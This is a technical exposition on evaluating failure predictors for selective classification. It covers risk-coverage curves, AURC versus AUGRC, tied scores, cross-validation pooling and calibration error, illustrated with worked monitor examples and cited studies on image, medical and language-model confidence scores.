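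Geifman and El-Yaniv measured both the error rate at a fixed coverage and the coverage at a target error rate. On ImageNet, they compared the softmax baseline with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and treats variation in the answers as a sign of uncertainty. When each method kept 60% of its predictions, the error rate among them was 10% for the baseline and more than 20% for dropout. They also took a CIFAR-10 network with an error rate of about 6.5% and chose thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below a target with high probability. The monitor accepted 96% of the test images with a target of 5%, and 79% with a target of 1%.

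The two readings can favour different systems. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. One is right 95% of the time and has the same confidence in every prediction. The other is right only 40% of the time, but is more confident in every correct prediction than in any wrong one. If an investor can tolerate 1% errors, the first model is useless, because its error rate is 5% however many predictions it keeps, while the second can keep its most confident 40% of predictions, which are all correct. If the investor needs predictions for 90% of the shares, 5% of the first model's predictions will be wrong, compared with 56% of the second's.

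Galil and colleagues found less extreme cases among 523 ImageNet classifiers. One vision transformer, a common type of image network, reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. Another network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach either accuracy at any coverage, because too many of its errors were among its most confident predictions.

### The false alarms behind a coverage figure

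The rejected predictions are either detected failures or false alarms. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the rejected share is therefore

1 − c = πd + (1 − π)f

and solving for f gives

false-alarm rate = ((1 − c) − πd) / (1 − π)

The failures that remain are a share π(1 − d) of all predictions, so

selective risk = π(1 − d) / c

If 5% of a classifier's predictions are wrong, the system keeps 90% of all predictions (its coverage), and the failure predictor flags 70% of the wrong ones, then the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct predictions that are flagged, is (0.10 − 0.035) / 0.95 = 6.8%. The selective risk, which is the share of kept predictions that are wrong, is 0.015 / 0.90 = 1.7%. Both rates match the counts in the original table.

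For a fixed classifier and coverage, the detection rate determines the other metrics. A monitor that detects more failures at 90% coverage must also raise fewer false alarms and have higher precision and lower selective risk, so all four metrics rank monitors in the same order. The rankings can differ when the monitors have different coverage or watch classifiers with different error rates.

The equation also limits the error rates a monitor can achieve at a given coverage. If 5% of predictions are failures, a monitor with 90% coverage rejects twice as many predictions as there are failures, so even a perfect ranking has a false-alarm rate of 5.3%. At 97% coverage, it rejects too few predictions to catch more than 60% of the failures.

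Selective risk does not count the correct predictions that a monitor rejects. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 experiment, the share of rejected images that had been classified correctly can be estimated from the network's overall error rate. It was about half with the 5% risk target and almost three quarters with the 1% target. The monitor rejects the easily detected failures first, so each further reduction in risk means rejecting more correct predictions.

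An evaluator who looks only at selective risk will therefore favour rejecting too many predictions. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) apply the measure to language models that check scientific claims, with no penalty for withholding an answer. On that assumption alone, the best system would never answer, so they minimise selective risk subject to a constraint on coverage. Selective risk means little without such a constraint.

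### The curves of Monitors A and B

As Monitor A rejects the 300 failures at the top of its ranking, its risk drops from 5% to 2.1% (200 / 9,700). The rest of its ranking is random, so it then rejects failures and correct predictions in proportion to their numbers, and the curve stays flat to its left end.

Monitor B's risk falls slowly at first, because only 11.6% of its top group of 4,300 are failures. For coverage c above 57%, the risk is 0.116 × (c − 0.57) / c. At 57% coverage, the monitor has rejected the whole group and no failures remain.

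| Coverage | Monitor A | Monitor B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 97% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 80% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| 70% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 57% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

Monitor A is as good as a perfect ranking down to 97% coverage. The curves cross at about 69% coverage, at the same threshold settings where the two ROC curves cross, and Monitor B is better at lower coverage.

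The monitors differ more clearly when the table is read by target risk, the error rate allowed among accepted predictions. At a target of 3%, Monitor A can accept 98% of the predictions and Monitor B only 77%. At 1%, Monitor B can still accept 62%, but no threshold works for Monitor A, whose lowest achievable error rate is just above 2%. Monitor B can accept 57% of the predictions with no errors, but it then raises 3,800 false alarms.

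Galil and colleagues point out that two curves are not necessarily comparable unless one lies below the other throughout. They found that the curves for EfficientNet-V2-XL and a smaller vision transformer cross. EfficientNet had better overall accuracy and a better area under the curve, which summarizes all coverages in one number. But only the transformer could exceed 95% accuracy, which it did at every coverage below 50%.

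### Errors in a dangerous class

Selective risk counts all errors equally, and it can fall while the error rate among accepted predictions rises for one group of inputs. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 predictions concern an unusual kind of patient. The classifier relies on a misleading cue for these patients, so it gets 40 of them wrong with high confidence and 60 right with low confidence. The monitor rejects 5 of the 40 and 50 of the 60. Overall selective risk may still fall from 5% to 1.7%, but the error rate among accepted predictions for this group rises from 40% to 35 / 45, or 78%.

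Jones, Sagawa and colleagues observed this in practice in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They split each of five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, in which classifiers are known to pick up misleading cues, into groups by the true label and the cue. In one of the X-ray groups, for example, patients had fluid around the lung but no chest tube, the usual treatment. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss these patients, who may still be undiagnosed.

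On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the monitor rejected more predictions. The group with the lowest initial accuracy benefited much less. Its accuracy fell on CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour in portraits, and moved up and down on three other datasets. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

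Some of this could come from the groups having different accuracies to begin with. Jones and colleagues therefore built a reference that accepts as many correct and wrong predictions as the real monitor at each threshold but picks them without regard to group. The real monitors did substantially worse than this reference for the worst group. When Jones and colleagues trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group, rejection helped all the groups, but this training needs group labels that are often unavailable.

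The remedy is to calculate the error rate among accepted predictions separately for the class that matters. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) did this for photographs of the retina. Their network sorts each photograph into one of four grades of diabetic eye disease, and the upper two grades need treatment. They ran it 30 times per photograph with randomly varied weights, averaged the probabilities and compared ten failure scores. Their main measure is a miss rate. It is the share of photographs that the network places in the lower two grades, among accepted photographs that show disease needing treatment.

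At 80% coverage, the softmax baseline had the lowest selective risk of the ten scores, at 15.4%, but the highest miss rate, at 43.9%. A score based on how much the 30 runs differed on the two serious grades had the highest selective risk, 17.3%, and the lowest miss rate, 30.2%. About 70% of the test photographs show no disease, so selective risk depends mainly on how the monitor handles healthy eyes.

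The miss rate is also a rate among accepted cases, so it can look bad for a monitor that sends many sick patients to a doctor. Of the 1,777 test photographs of cases that needed treatment, the disagreement score accepted 1,293, while entropy, with a miss rate of 40.1%, accepted only about 1,029. The network therefore missed about 390 cases under the disagreement score and 413 under entropy, a difference of only 23 despite a gap of ten percentage points in the miss rate. If doctors catch the cases that reach them, the number of missed cases is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the disagreement score offers far less benefit.

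Toure and Stephens also compute the area under the miss-rate curve, which averages the miss rate over all coverages. They warn that this average can rank scores differently from the miss rate at the coverage in use, as happened when they switched to a network with Monte Carlo dropout. A score that rises when the runs shift probability back and forth between the mild and the serious grades had the lowest area, 0.197, compared with 0.249 for entropy. At 80% coverage, however, entropy missed 29.4% of the accepted serious cases and the other score missed 31.6%. They write in a figure caption that the score with the lowest area is best at every coverage, but these numbers contradict that. The uncertainty intervals at 80% overlap slightly, so entropy's advantage there is uncertain, but a clinic that rejects a fifth of its photographs has no good reason to prefer the other score because of its lower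 area.

### The noisy left end

At low coverage, selective risk is a ratio of two small counts. If the most trusted prediction is wrong, the curve starts at 100%, then drops to 50%, 33% and 25% as correct predictions follow. If the first failure is the 20th most trusted prediction, the curve stays at 0% until that point, then jumps to 5%.

The measured risk is a proportion, so its standard error is √(r(1 − r) / n), where r is the true risk and n is the number of accepted predictions. At Monitor A's 2.1% risk, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points for 9,000 accepted predictions and 1.4 points for 100. The 100 predictions that Monitor A ranks as least likely to fail also have about a one in eight chance of containing no failures. An evaluator could then conclude that Monitor A reaches zero risk at 1% coverage, although its true risk is the same at every coverage.

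Curves for a single class or group are even noisier, because each uses only some of the accepted predictions. Jones and colleagues note that this makes their accuracy estimates unreliable at low coverage, and on the three datasets with mixed results, the only sizeable gains for the worst group were also at low coverage. Tied scores are also a problem. If a thousand predictions share the lowest failure score, no threshold can separate them, and any curve drawn through that stretch depends on how the software sorts them.

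Ao and colleagues argue that very low coverage matters little, because users are unlikely to discard more than half of their data. That is probably right for most systems, but a system that needs 99% accuracy from the best transformer in Galil and colleagues' comparison has to reject 53% of the images. The error-rate estimate at that coverage is not especially noisy, because 47% of ImageNet's standard 50,000-image test set is still 23,500 predictions.

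## Areas under the risk-coverage curve

When two risk-coverage curves cross, neither monitor is better at every coverage. Researchers who want to rank a dozen failure predictors therefore usually reduce each curve to one number. The most common is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018. It is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For n predictions sorted from most to least trusted, with e_k failures among the first k,

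AURC = (1 / n) × Σ e_k / k, summed over k = 1, …, n

In the earlier example of ten predictions with failures at positions 4, 8 and 10, the selective risks add up to 1.53, so the AURC is 0.153. The perfect order has an AURC of 0.065. Random orders have an average AURC of 0.30, which equals the classifier's error rate.

### Excess and normalised AURC

AURC depends on both the classifier's error rate and how well the scores rank its errors. Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure of the ranking alone, so they subtracted AURC*, the AURC of a perfect ranking for the same classifier, from the AURC. The difference is the excess AURC, which is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088 in the example.

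The subtraction does not remove the influence of accuracy. For a large test set with failure prevalence π, the area under the perfect curve is

AURC* = π + (1 − π) ln(1 − π)

Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy, as Galil and colleagues and Cattelan and Silva also found. If a fraction π of predictions fail, random scores have an AURC of π, so their excess AURC is −(1 − π) ln(1 − π). This excess is 0.049 when 5% of predictions fail and 0.25 when 30% fail, although the scores are equally useless in both cases.

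Cattelan and Silva's normalised AURC divides the excess by the largest value it should reasonably take, the gap between a random and a perfect order:

normalised AURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (π − AURC*)

A perfect order now gets 0 and a random order gets 1 on average, whatever the error rate. The ten predictions get 0.38. This fixes the scale, but for any one classifier the new number is AURC shifted and stretched, so it ranks failure predictors the same way. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to that ranking in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, arguing that AURC gives far too much weight to a few failures.

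### How much one failure adds

Suppose a failure has rank r, where rank 1 is the most trusted prediction. The monitor accepts it whenever it accepts r or more predictions, and among k accepted predictions it adds 1/k to the selective risk. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

(1 / n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n)

In the example, the failure at position 4 adds 0.110 to the area, which is 72% of the total. The failure at position 8 adds 0.034 and the one at position 10 adds 0.010.

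*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weighting for unlimited data. A failure has weight −ln u, where u is the share of predictions that the monitor rates at least as trustworthy as the failed one. This weight grows without limit toward the top of the ranking, as u approaches 0. The weights average exactly 1 over all predictions, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with weight moved from the predictions rated least trustworthy to those rated most trustworthy.

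Traub and colleagues propose a replacement, AUGRC, in which a failure adds (n − r + 1) / n², a weight that falls linearly with r. (Their appendix has n − r − 1, but the sum they describe gives n − r + 1.) The table compares the two weights for 1,000 predictions, in thousandths.

| Rank of the failure | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most trusted) | 7.49 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 4.66 | 0.99 |
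| 100 | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

AURC gives the failure with the highest confidence score about 11 times as much weight as a failure at rank 500, while AUGRC gives it about twice as much. The two measures give nearly the same weight to failures in the lower part of the ranking.

The steep weights can produce odd verdicts. Consider three invented rankings of 20 predictions each.

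| Ranking | Positions of the failures | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.0525 |
| Y | 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.0525 |
| Z | 9, 10 and 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.0825 |

X and Y have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the AURC of X is two and a half times as high because X ranks one failure first. Z has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than X, but a better AURC. Traub and colleagues use a similar toy example of 20 predictions to argue that AURC can improve after a change for the worse.

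### Generalized risk and AUGRC

AUGRC is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. Generalized risk is the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. The monitor that accepts 9,000 of 10,000 predictions, 150 of them wrong, has a generalized risk of 1.5% and a selective risk of 1.7%.

Traub and colleagues think the two risks have different uses. Selective risk is useful to a patient whose scan the system has already accepted, because it gives the probability that the diagnosis is wrong. A developer comparing methods over many thresholds does not yet know which scans the system will accept, and so needs the generalized risk, which is the probability that any incoming scan will become a silent failure.

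At one fixed coverage c the choice makes no difference to a comparison, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by c. The two measures diverge only when an evaluator averages over coverages. In AURC, the generalized risk at 10% coverage counts ten times over and at 1% coverage a hundred times over. AUGRC counts every coverage once:

AUGRC = (1 / n) × Σ e_k / n, summed over k = 1, …, n

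It lies between 0 and ½, and multiplying it by 10,000 gives the number of silent failures per 10,000 predictions, averaged over all coverages.

For failures that are simply right or wrong, AUGRC depends on only two quantities, the classifier's accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

The formula comes from counting pairs. A failure's weight in AUGRC grows with the number of predictions that the monitor trusts less than that failure. Each correct prediction among these forms a wrongly ranked pair with the failure. With m failures and n − m correct predictions, there are (1 − AUROC) × m × (n − m) such pairs, and dividing by n² gives the first term. The rest are other failures, which form about m² / 2 pairs in total, and dividing by n² gives the second term.

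If two predictions are drawn at random, AUGRC is the probability that the first is a failure and the monitor gives it a higher confidence score than the second. Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that both are failures, or that one is a failure and has a higher confidence score than the other, which is correct. But that probability is twice AUGRC.

They derive the measure from five requirements for any single number that covers all thresholds:

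- It should respond both to the classifier's accuracy and to the quality of the ranking.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
- It should judge a ranking by how many swaps separate it from a perfect one, as AUROC does.
- It should work with any failure score, including scores that come from outside the classifier.
- It should allow other definitions of error than right or wrong.

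By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five. AUROC fails the first because it does not account for accuracy. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, fails the fourth because it requires scores that come directly from the classifier's output. AURC fails the second and third.

F1-AUC, an earlier measure from Malinin and colleagues on which higher is better, fails in the least expected way. A perfect ranking scores 2 × acc × [1 + ln((1 + 1/acc) / 4)], which peaks at an accuracy of about 56% and then falls. The score is 0.71 for a classifier that is right 56% of the time, but only 0.63 for one that is right 95% of the time.

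The case against AURC is weaker than the list of requirements suggests. The third requirement nearly defines ranking quality as AUROC, and AURC violates the second only if AUROC is the right measure of ranking quality. Anyone who believes that errors at the top of the ranking deserve extra weight will reject the third requirement, and can then consider ranking Y better than ranking X. No list of formal properties can settle the choice of metric, because it depends on the use, as McDermott and colleagues argue about AUPR.

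### Why the classifier's accuracy has to count

A system with a lower AUROC can still have a better (lower) AUGRC if its classifier makes fewer errors. Suppose one system has a classifier with 90% accuracy and a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.90. Its AUGRC is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10² / 2 = 0.0140. A second system has 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, which gives an AUGRC of 0.0084. Averaged over coverages, the first system accepts 140 silent failures per 10,000 predictions and the second accepts 84.

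This matters because changing the failure score often changes the classifier too. For example, dropout and outlier exposure alter the network's training. Zhu and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks had equal AUROCs but different error rates, and the formula gives them AUGRCs of 0.0035 and 0.0048.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They asked language models to diagnose rare diseases from lists of symptoms. On the rarest diseases, Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked its own answers well, with an AUROC of 0.905, but it put the right disease first in only 4.3% of cases. So if it answers only the 10% of cases in which it is most confident, at most 43% of those answers can be right. Its AUGRC is roughly 0.46, close to the maximum of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would lower it by less than 0.01. Before comparing confidence scores, Jiang and colleagues recommend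 checking the highest accuracy possible on the answered cases, which is overall accuracy divided by coverage. They call this a necessary condition only, since a model can pass the check and still perform badly.

The formula also shows how strongly AUGRC depends on accuracy. Its partial derivative is −acc × (1 − acc) with respect to AUROC and −[acc × (1 − AUROC) + AUROC × (1 − acc)] with respect to accuracy. Traub and colleagues prove that their second requirement holds by showing that both derivatives are always negative. At 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80, one extra percentage point of accuracy lowers AUGRC about as much as raising AUROC by 0.05. When a table compares AUGRC across several classifiers, the differences may therefore mostly reflect accuracy, so it is worth reporting accuracy and AUROC as well.

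When several failure predictors are tested on the same trained classifier, the second term of the formula is constant and the first falls linearly as AUROC rises. AUGRC therefore ranks the predictors in the same order as AUROC, though its values are easier to interpret.

### Thirteen scores on six datasets

Traub and colleagues tested how much the choice of area matters on FD-Shifts, an existing benchmark for failure detection. They ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. To separate real differences from chance, they resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets, and significance tests indicated that the ranking under each measure was stable.

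The choice of area matters, but less often than "five out of six" suggests, because that count also reflects differences in training settings. For some methods, they chose settings such as whether to use dropout separately for each measure, so the AURC and AUGRC rankings sometimes compared different networks under one name. They also give ranks on the original test sets with the same settings for both measures. In those rankings, the same three methods lead on four of the six datasets, and a new method enters the top three only on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On BREEDS, one of the other four, an entropy score from a method called DeepGamblers moves from seventh place to second when the settings are chosen separately, but from joint first to second when they are the same.

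The change in ranking on CIFAR-10 is the most informative. Traub and colleagues compare the confidence score that DeepGamblers learns during training to the entropy of predictions under Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers has the more accurate classifier and the better AUROC, but the dropout score has the better AURC. With equal settings, the learned score ranks eighth of 13 by AURC and third by AUGRC.

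Very few images cause this reversal. The DeepGamblers network made 446 errors on the 10,000 test images, and four of them, at coverages up to about 27%, produce the first four peaks in its selective risk. Traub and colleagues found that the images each method misclassified most confidently were hard to identify or had the wrong label. If a network confidently recognises a cat that is mislabelled, its correct prediction counts as a failure at the top of its confidence ranking. With 10,000 images, one such failure can raise AURC by as much as 9.8 / 10,000, but AUGRC by at most 1 / 10,000.

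### When a trusted failure should weigh more

Steep weights may still be right in principle, despite the argument from bad labels. In AUGRC, a failure's weight is proportional to the share of coverages at which the monitor accepts it, so failures the monitor trusts more already count for more. AURC also divides by the number of accepted predictions, so one failure among 10 accepted predictions counts a hundred times as much as one among 1,000. This is reasonable if users have been promised a certain error rate among the answers the system gives, but less so if the harm depends on the total number of failures the monitor accepts.

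Monitors A and B show both sides. They watch the same classifier and have the same AUROC, so they tie on AUGRC:

0.20 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05² / 2 = 0.01075

Monitor A has an AURC of 0.0211 (0.41 normalised) and Monitor B has an AURC of 0.0127 (0.24 normalised), so B is clearly better by this metric. Their AUGRCs are the same. At 90% coverage, however, A accepts 186 failures and B accepts 384, so a hospital whose doctors can review a tenth of the scans should choose A.

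Monitor B has the lower AURC because it accepts no failures at coverages below 57%. That range accounts for more than half of Monitor A's AURC. If an evaluator excludes coverages below some cutoff, Monitor A has the lower area whenever the cutoff is above about 40%. B's lower AURC is therefore a reason to choose it only for someone who might reject more than 60% of predictions. However, only Monitor B can meet a 1% error limit.

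Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverages are irrelevant. Between 80% and 100% coverage, the average generalized risk is 2.1% for Monitor A and 3.8% for Monitor B, so the two no longer tie. As with partial AUROC, the result depends on the chosen range, so the evaluator should set the range based on the application before anyone looks at the curves.

Neither area distinguishes between kinds of error unless the evaluator assigns them different losses. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared one network with an ensemble that averages its probabilities with those of a second network. The ensemble halved AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022. At full coverage, it made 25 errors on 917 cell images, compared with 31 for the single network. However, it missed 14 abnormal cells, compared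 with 10, so at full coverage it does more harm if a missed abnormality is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false positive. Albzour and Lam call for a risk-coverage curve based on clinical harm. Generalized risk allows this, because each failure can be weighted by its harm instead of counting as 1, but the simple formula with accuracy and AUROC then no longer applies.

### Estimates from small test sets

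An AURC calculated on a test set estimates the value on unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues examine two ways to calculate this estimate. The first, the usual AURC, uses the sums of 1/k above. The second replaces each sum with ln((n + 1) / r), which is always slightly lower. For the ten example predictions, the two methods give 0.153 and 0.143. Both approach the true value as the test set grows. Their error shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n), so ten times as many predictions reduce it by a factor of roughly 2.7.

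The estimated weights are least reliable for the most trusted predictions, which have the largest weights. With 1,000 predictions, the standard error of the weight is about 0.03 for a prediction in the middle of the ranking and about 0.8 for the second most trusted one. Both methods also tend to give the most trusted predictions too little weight. With 100 predictions, no weight can exceed 5.2, although a prediction in the top 0.01% of the population should have a weight of at least 9.2.

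Zhou and colleagues also tested SELE, a simpler lower bound on AURC that Franc and colleagues had proposed because it seemed easier to optimise. They split test sets of photographs and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 and compared each estimate with the AURC of the whole set. The error of their two estimators fell steadily as the batches grew. SELE stayed too low, and doubling it usually made it too high. But SELE worked about as well as their estimators as a training objective. One CIFAR-10 network had an AURC of 0.0497 after further training with the usual loss, compared with 0.0447 after further training with either SELE or the first estimator.

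Software implementations also compute these areas slightly differently, so areas from two papers are comparable only if both used the same convention. For the ten predictions, averaging the generalized risks gives an AUGRC of 0.110, while the formula gives 0.095. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero at zero coverage, gives exactly the formula's value. The gap between the average and the formula is (1 − acc) / (2n), which is negligible for 10,000 predictions but not for ten. Albzour and Lam start their AURC at a coverage of 1/n instead of 0 and divide by the width of the remaining range, which makes their values slightly larger than those of some other definitions.

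### Tied scores

Ties can cause much larger errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 predictions share the highest confidence and one of them is wrong. The wrong prediction adds 0.0075 to AURC if the software sorts it first among the 100 and 0.0023 if last. The right figure is 0.0033, the average over all orders of the tied predictions. Code that sorts the scores and adds up the errors does not produce this average, but Zhou and colleagues' definition of AURC does, because it accepts all tied predictions together.

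Jiang and colleagues found a severe case of tied confidence scores in Exomiser, a program that ranks genes by how well they match a patient's symptoms. They tried to select the tenth of 939 patients with very rare diseases for whom the program was most confident. When they used the top candidate's score to measure confidence, 228 patients tied for the highest confidence, so the accuracy of the selected tenth could range from 0% to 4.3% depending on how the tied patients were ordered. When they used the gap between the first and second candidates' scores instead, the most confident tenth had an accuracy of 29.0%, compared with 13.3% for all patients.

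Even a conversion that should preserve the order of the scores can create ties. LIRICAL, another diagnostic program, reports each result as both a likelihood ratio and a probability. In 79.8% of cases the probability was at the top of its range, and in 28.0% the computed gap between the first two candidates was exactly zero.

The treatment of ties changed the conclusion of *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026), which tested ways to predict whether a language model's reasoning on a mathematics problem ends in the right answer. One was a filter meant to accept fewer wrong answers than a simpler rule at the same coverage. An important input to the filter could take only six values, so many scores were tied, and the threshold accepted tied answers in whole blocks. In one test the filter accepted 87.3% of the answers instead of the intended 59.3%. With ties handled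 this way, none of the eight comparisons showed a clear improvement. Cochran then accepted exactly the intended number of answers, broke ties at random and averaged over 100 draws. The filter then did better in four of the eight comparisons, with uncertainty intervals that excluded zero.

### Truncated ranges and pooled folds

Cochran's study also shows that an area cannot be checked exactly when the paper reporting it does not state the range of coverage. Zhao's original paper proposed a yes-or-no signal that records whether the model's uncertainty about its answer falls at every step of the reasoning. Cochran compared this signal with the uncertainty at the last step alone, for four models on two sets of problems. By the area under the full risk-coverage curve, the last-step uncertainty was the better signal in seven of the eight combinations. When the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, a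 figure that Zhao used elsewhere, it was better in six. Zhao's paper does not say which range its areas cover. A yes-or-no signal is also at a disadvantage in any such area, because it leaves all predictions within each of its two groups tied.

When data is limited, researchers often use cross-validation. They split the data into parts, called folds. For each fold, they train a network on the other folds and test it on that one. They can calculate an AURC for each fold and average the results, or pool all the test predictions into one ranking and calculate a single AURC. For Albzour and Lam's five folds, the averages were 0.0045 for the single network and 0.0022 for the ensemble, while the pooled values were 0.0072 and 0.0020. Pooling thus increased the ensemble's advantage from a factor of 2 to 3.6.

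The two calculations differ because each fold has its own network and rescales the confidences in its own way. A confidence of 0.97 may be high in one fold and ordinary in another, but pooling treats the two as equal. A clinic would use one network with one scale, so the average over folds is closer to the performance it would see. Albzour and Lam therefore base their statistical tests on the per-fold values. Their most striking result uses the pooled ranking, in which the single network makes its first error at 18.3% coverage and the ensemble at 72.8%, though each figure depends on where one image ranks.

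The per-fold values are also based on few errors, since a fold contains about 183 images, of which five or six are misclassified. One additional error two thirds of the way down a fold's ranking would add about as much to that fold's area as the difference of 0.0023 between the two systems. The ensemble was better in all five folds, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the folds' training sets overlap, and Albzour and Lam advise caution about their own significance test (p = 0.028).

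## Whether a failure score can be read as a probability

AUROC, AURC and AUGRC depend only on the order of the failure scores. A doctor who sees a score of 0.2 next to a diagnosis, however, will probably take it as a one-in-five chance that the diagnosis is wrong. That reading is justified only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 20% of the predictions with a score of 0.2 are wrong, half of those with a score of 0.5 are wrong, and so on:

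P(prediction is wrong, given that s(x) = t) = t, for every score t that occurs

With a calibrated score, a user can choose a threshold from the costs alone. Under Chow's rule, which Zhu and colleagues restate for failure prediction, a system should reject a prediction when its probability of failure exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an accepted error. If a rejection costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.1. If the scores overstate the risk threefold, a prediction with a 4% probability of failure scores 0.12 and is wrongly rejected.

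Calibration of the failure score differs from calibration of the classifier's class probabilities. Class probabilities are calibrated in the strict sense if, among all inputs given the same list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as its probability implies. Most papers test only the top probability. The softmax failure score is one minus the top probability, so it is calibrated exactly when the top probability is. If a classifier is right on 60% of the inputs to which it gives class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its failure score of 0.4 is calibrated for those inputs, even if the second class is never correct. Other failure scores aren't tied to the top probability in this way. A distance computed inside the network isn't a probability, while a separate model trained to predict the classifier's errors can be calibrated even if the classifier is overconfident.

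### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Few predictions share the same score, so evaluators sort predictions into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin b, they calculate the average score s_b and the observed failure rate e_b. A reliability diagram plots the failure rate against the average score. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the score overstates the risk of failure in that bin. Many papers instead plot accuracy against confidence, in which case a point below the diagonal means overconfidence.

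The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |e_b − s_b|

ECE depends on the width of the bins. Suppose 1,000 predictions have a score of 0.02 and 6% of them fail, while another 1,000 have a score of 0.06 and 2% fail. With 15 bins of equal width, all 2,000 fall into the first bin, where the average score and the failure rate are both 4%, so ECE is zero. With 25 bins, the two groups separate and ECE is 0.04. But narrow bins contain fewer predictions, so chance affects their failure rates more. In a bin of 100 predictions whose stated and true risks are both 30%, chance alone produces an average gap of almost 4 percentage points between the score and the failure rate, so a small test set can make a calibrated score look miscalibrated.

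*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) uses ECE with 15 equal-width bins to compare uncertainty scores for a classifier that labels sentences as simple or complex in several languages. It also reports the average difference between confidence and accuracy, and the slope of a line fitted to correctness against confidence. The softmax baseline did best on the average difference, but two scores based on Monte Carlo dropout did well on the slope and on ECE. One is a variance and the other a measure of information, so neither is a probability. Khallaf and Sharoff normalised every uncertainty score and subtracted it from one to get a confidence, so the resulting ECE depends partly on the normalisation.

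### Calibrated scores that rank badly, and the reverse

If 5% of predictions are wrong, a score of 0.05 for every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate wrong predictions from correct ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Squaring a calibrated score leaves its AUROC unchanged but ruins its calibration, because predictions that scored 0.5 now score 0.25, although half of them are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) raise the true probability of the predicted class to the power of 1,000. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.00004, yet rejecting the predictions with the lowest confidence first is still the best possible order.

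Two monitors can be perfectly calibrated and have the same AUROC, yet give very different scores. Monitor A gives 300 predictions a score of 100% and the other 9,700 a score of 2.1%, which is the failure rate among them. Monitor B gives 4,300 predictions a score of 11.6% and the rest a score of zero. Both have an ECE of zero and, counting ties as half, an AUROC of 0.80.

An engineer can calibrate a score after training by fitting a function from scores to observed failure rates on labelled data. If the function is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the predictions, and therefore AUROC, the risk-coverage curve and the detection rate at any given false-alarm rate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) likewise notes that when a language model grades several candidate answers, no strictly increasing rescaling of the grades can change which answer comes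 first.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, conclude that order-preserving calibration can't bring a monitor closer to a perfect ranking. They count histogram binning, which replaces every score in an interval with one value, as order-preserving. But they later warn that it makes all predictions in an interval tie, so the choice of which ones to reject becomes random. Histogram binning can therefore damage a ranking that a strictly increasing function would leave intact.

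### How rare failures flatter the calibration error

ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it. When failures are rare, most predictions have low scores, so the few with scores high enough to raise an alarm hardly affect the average.

Suppose a failure predictor gives 9,900 of 10,000 predictions a score of 0.02, and 198 of these, exactly 2%, are wrong. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.9, but only 30 of them are wrong. The first group adds nothing to ECE and the second adds 0.01 × 0.60, so ECE is only 0.006 even though the scores in the second group overstate the risk threefold. A predictor that gives every prediction a score of zero has an ECE equal to the failure prevalence, which is only 0.005 if 0.5% of predictions fail.

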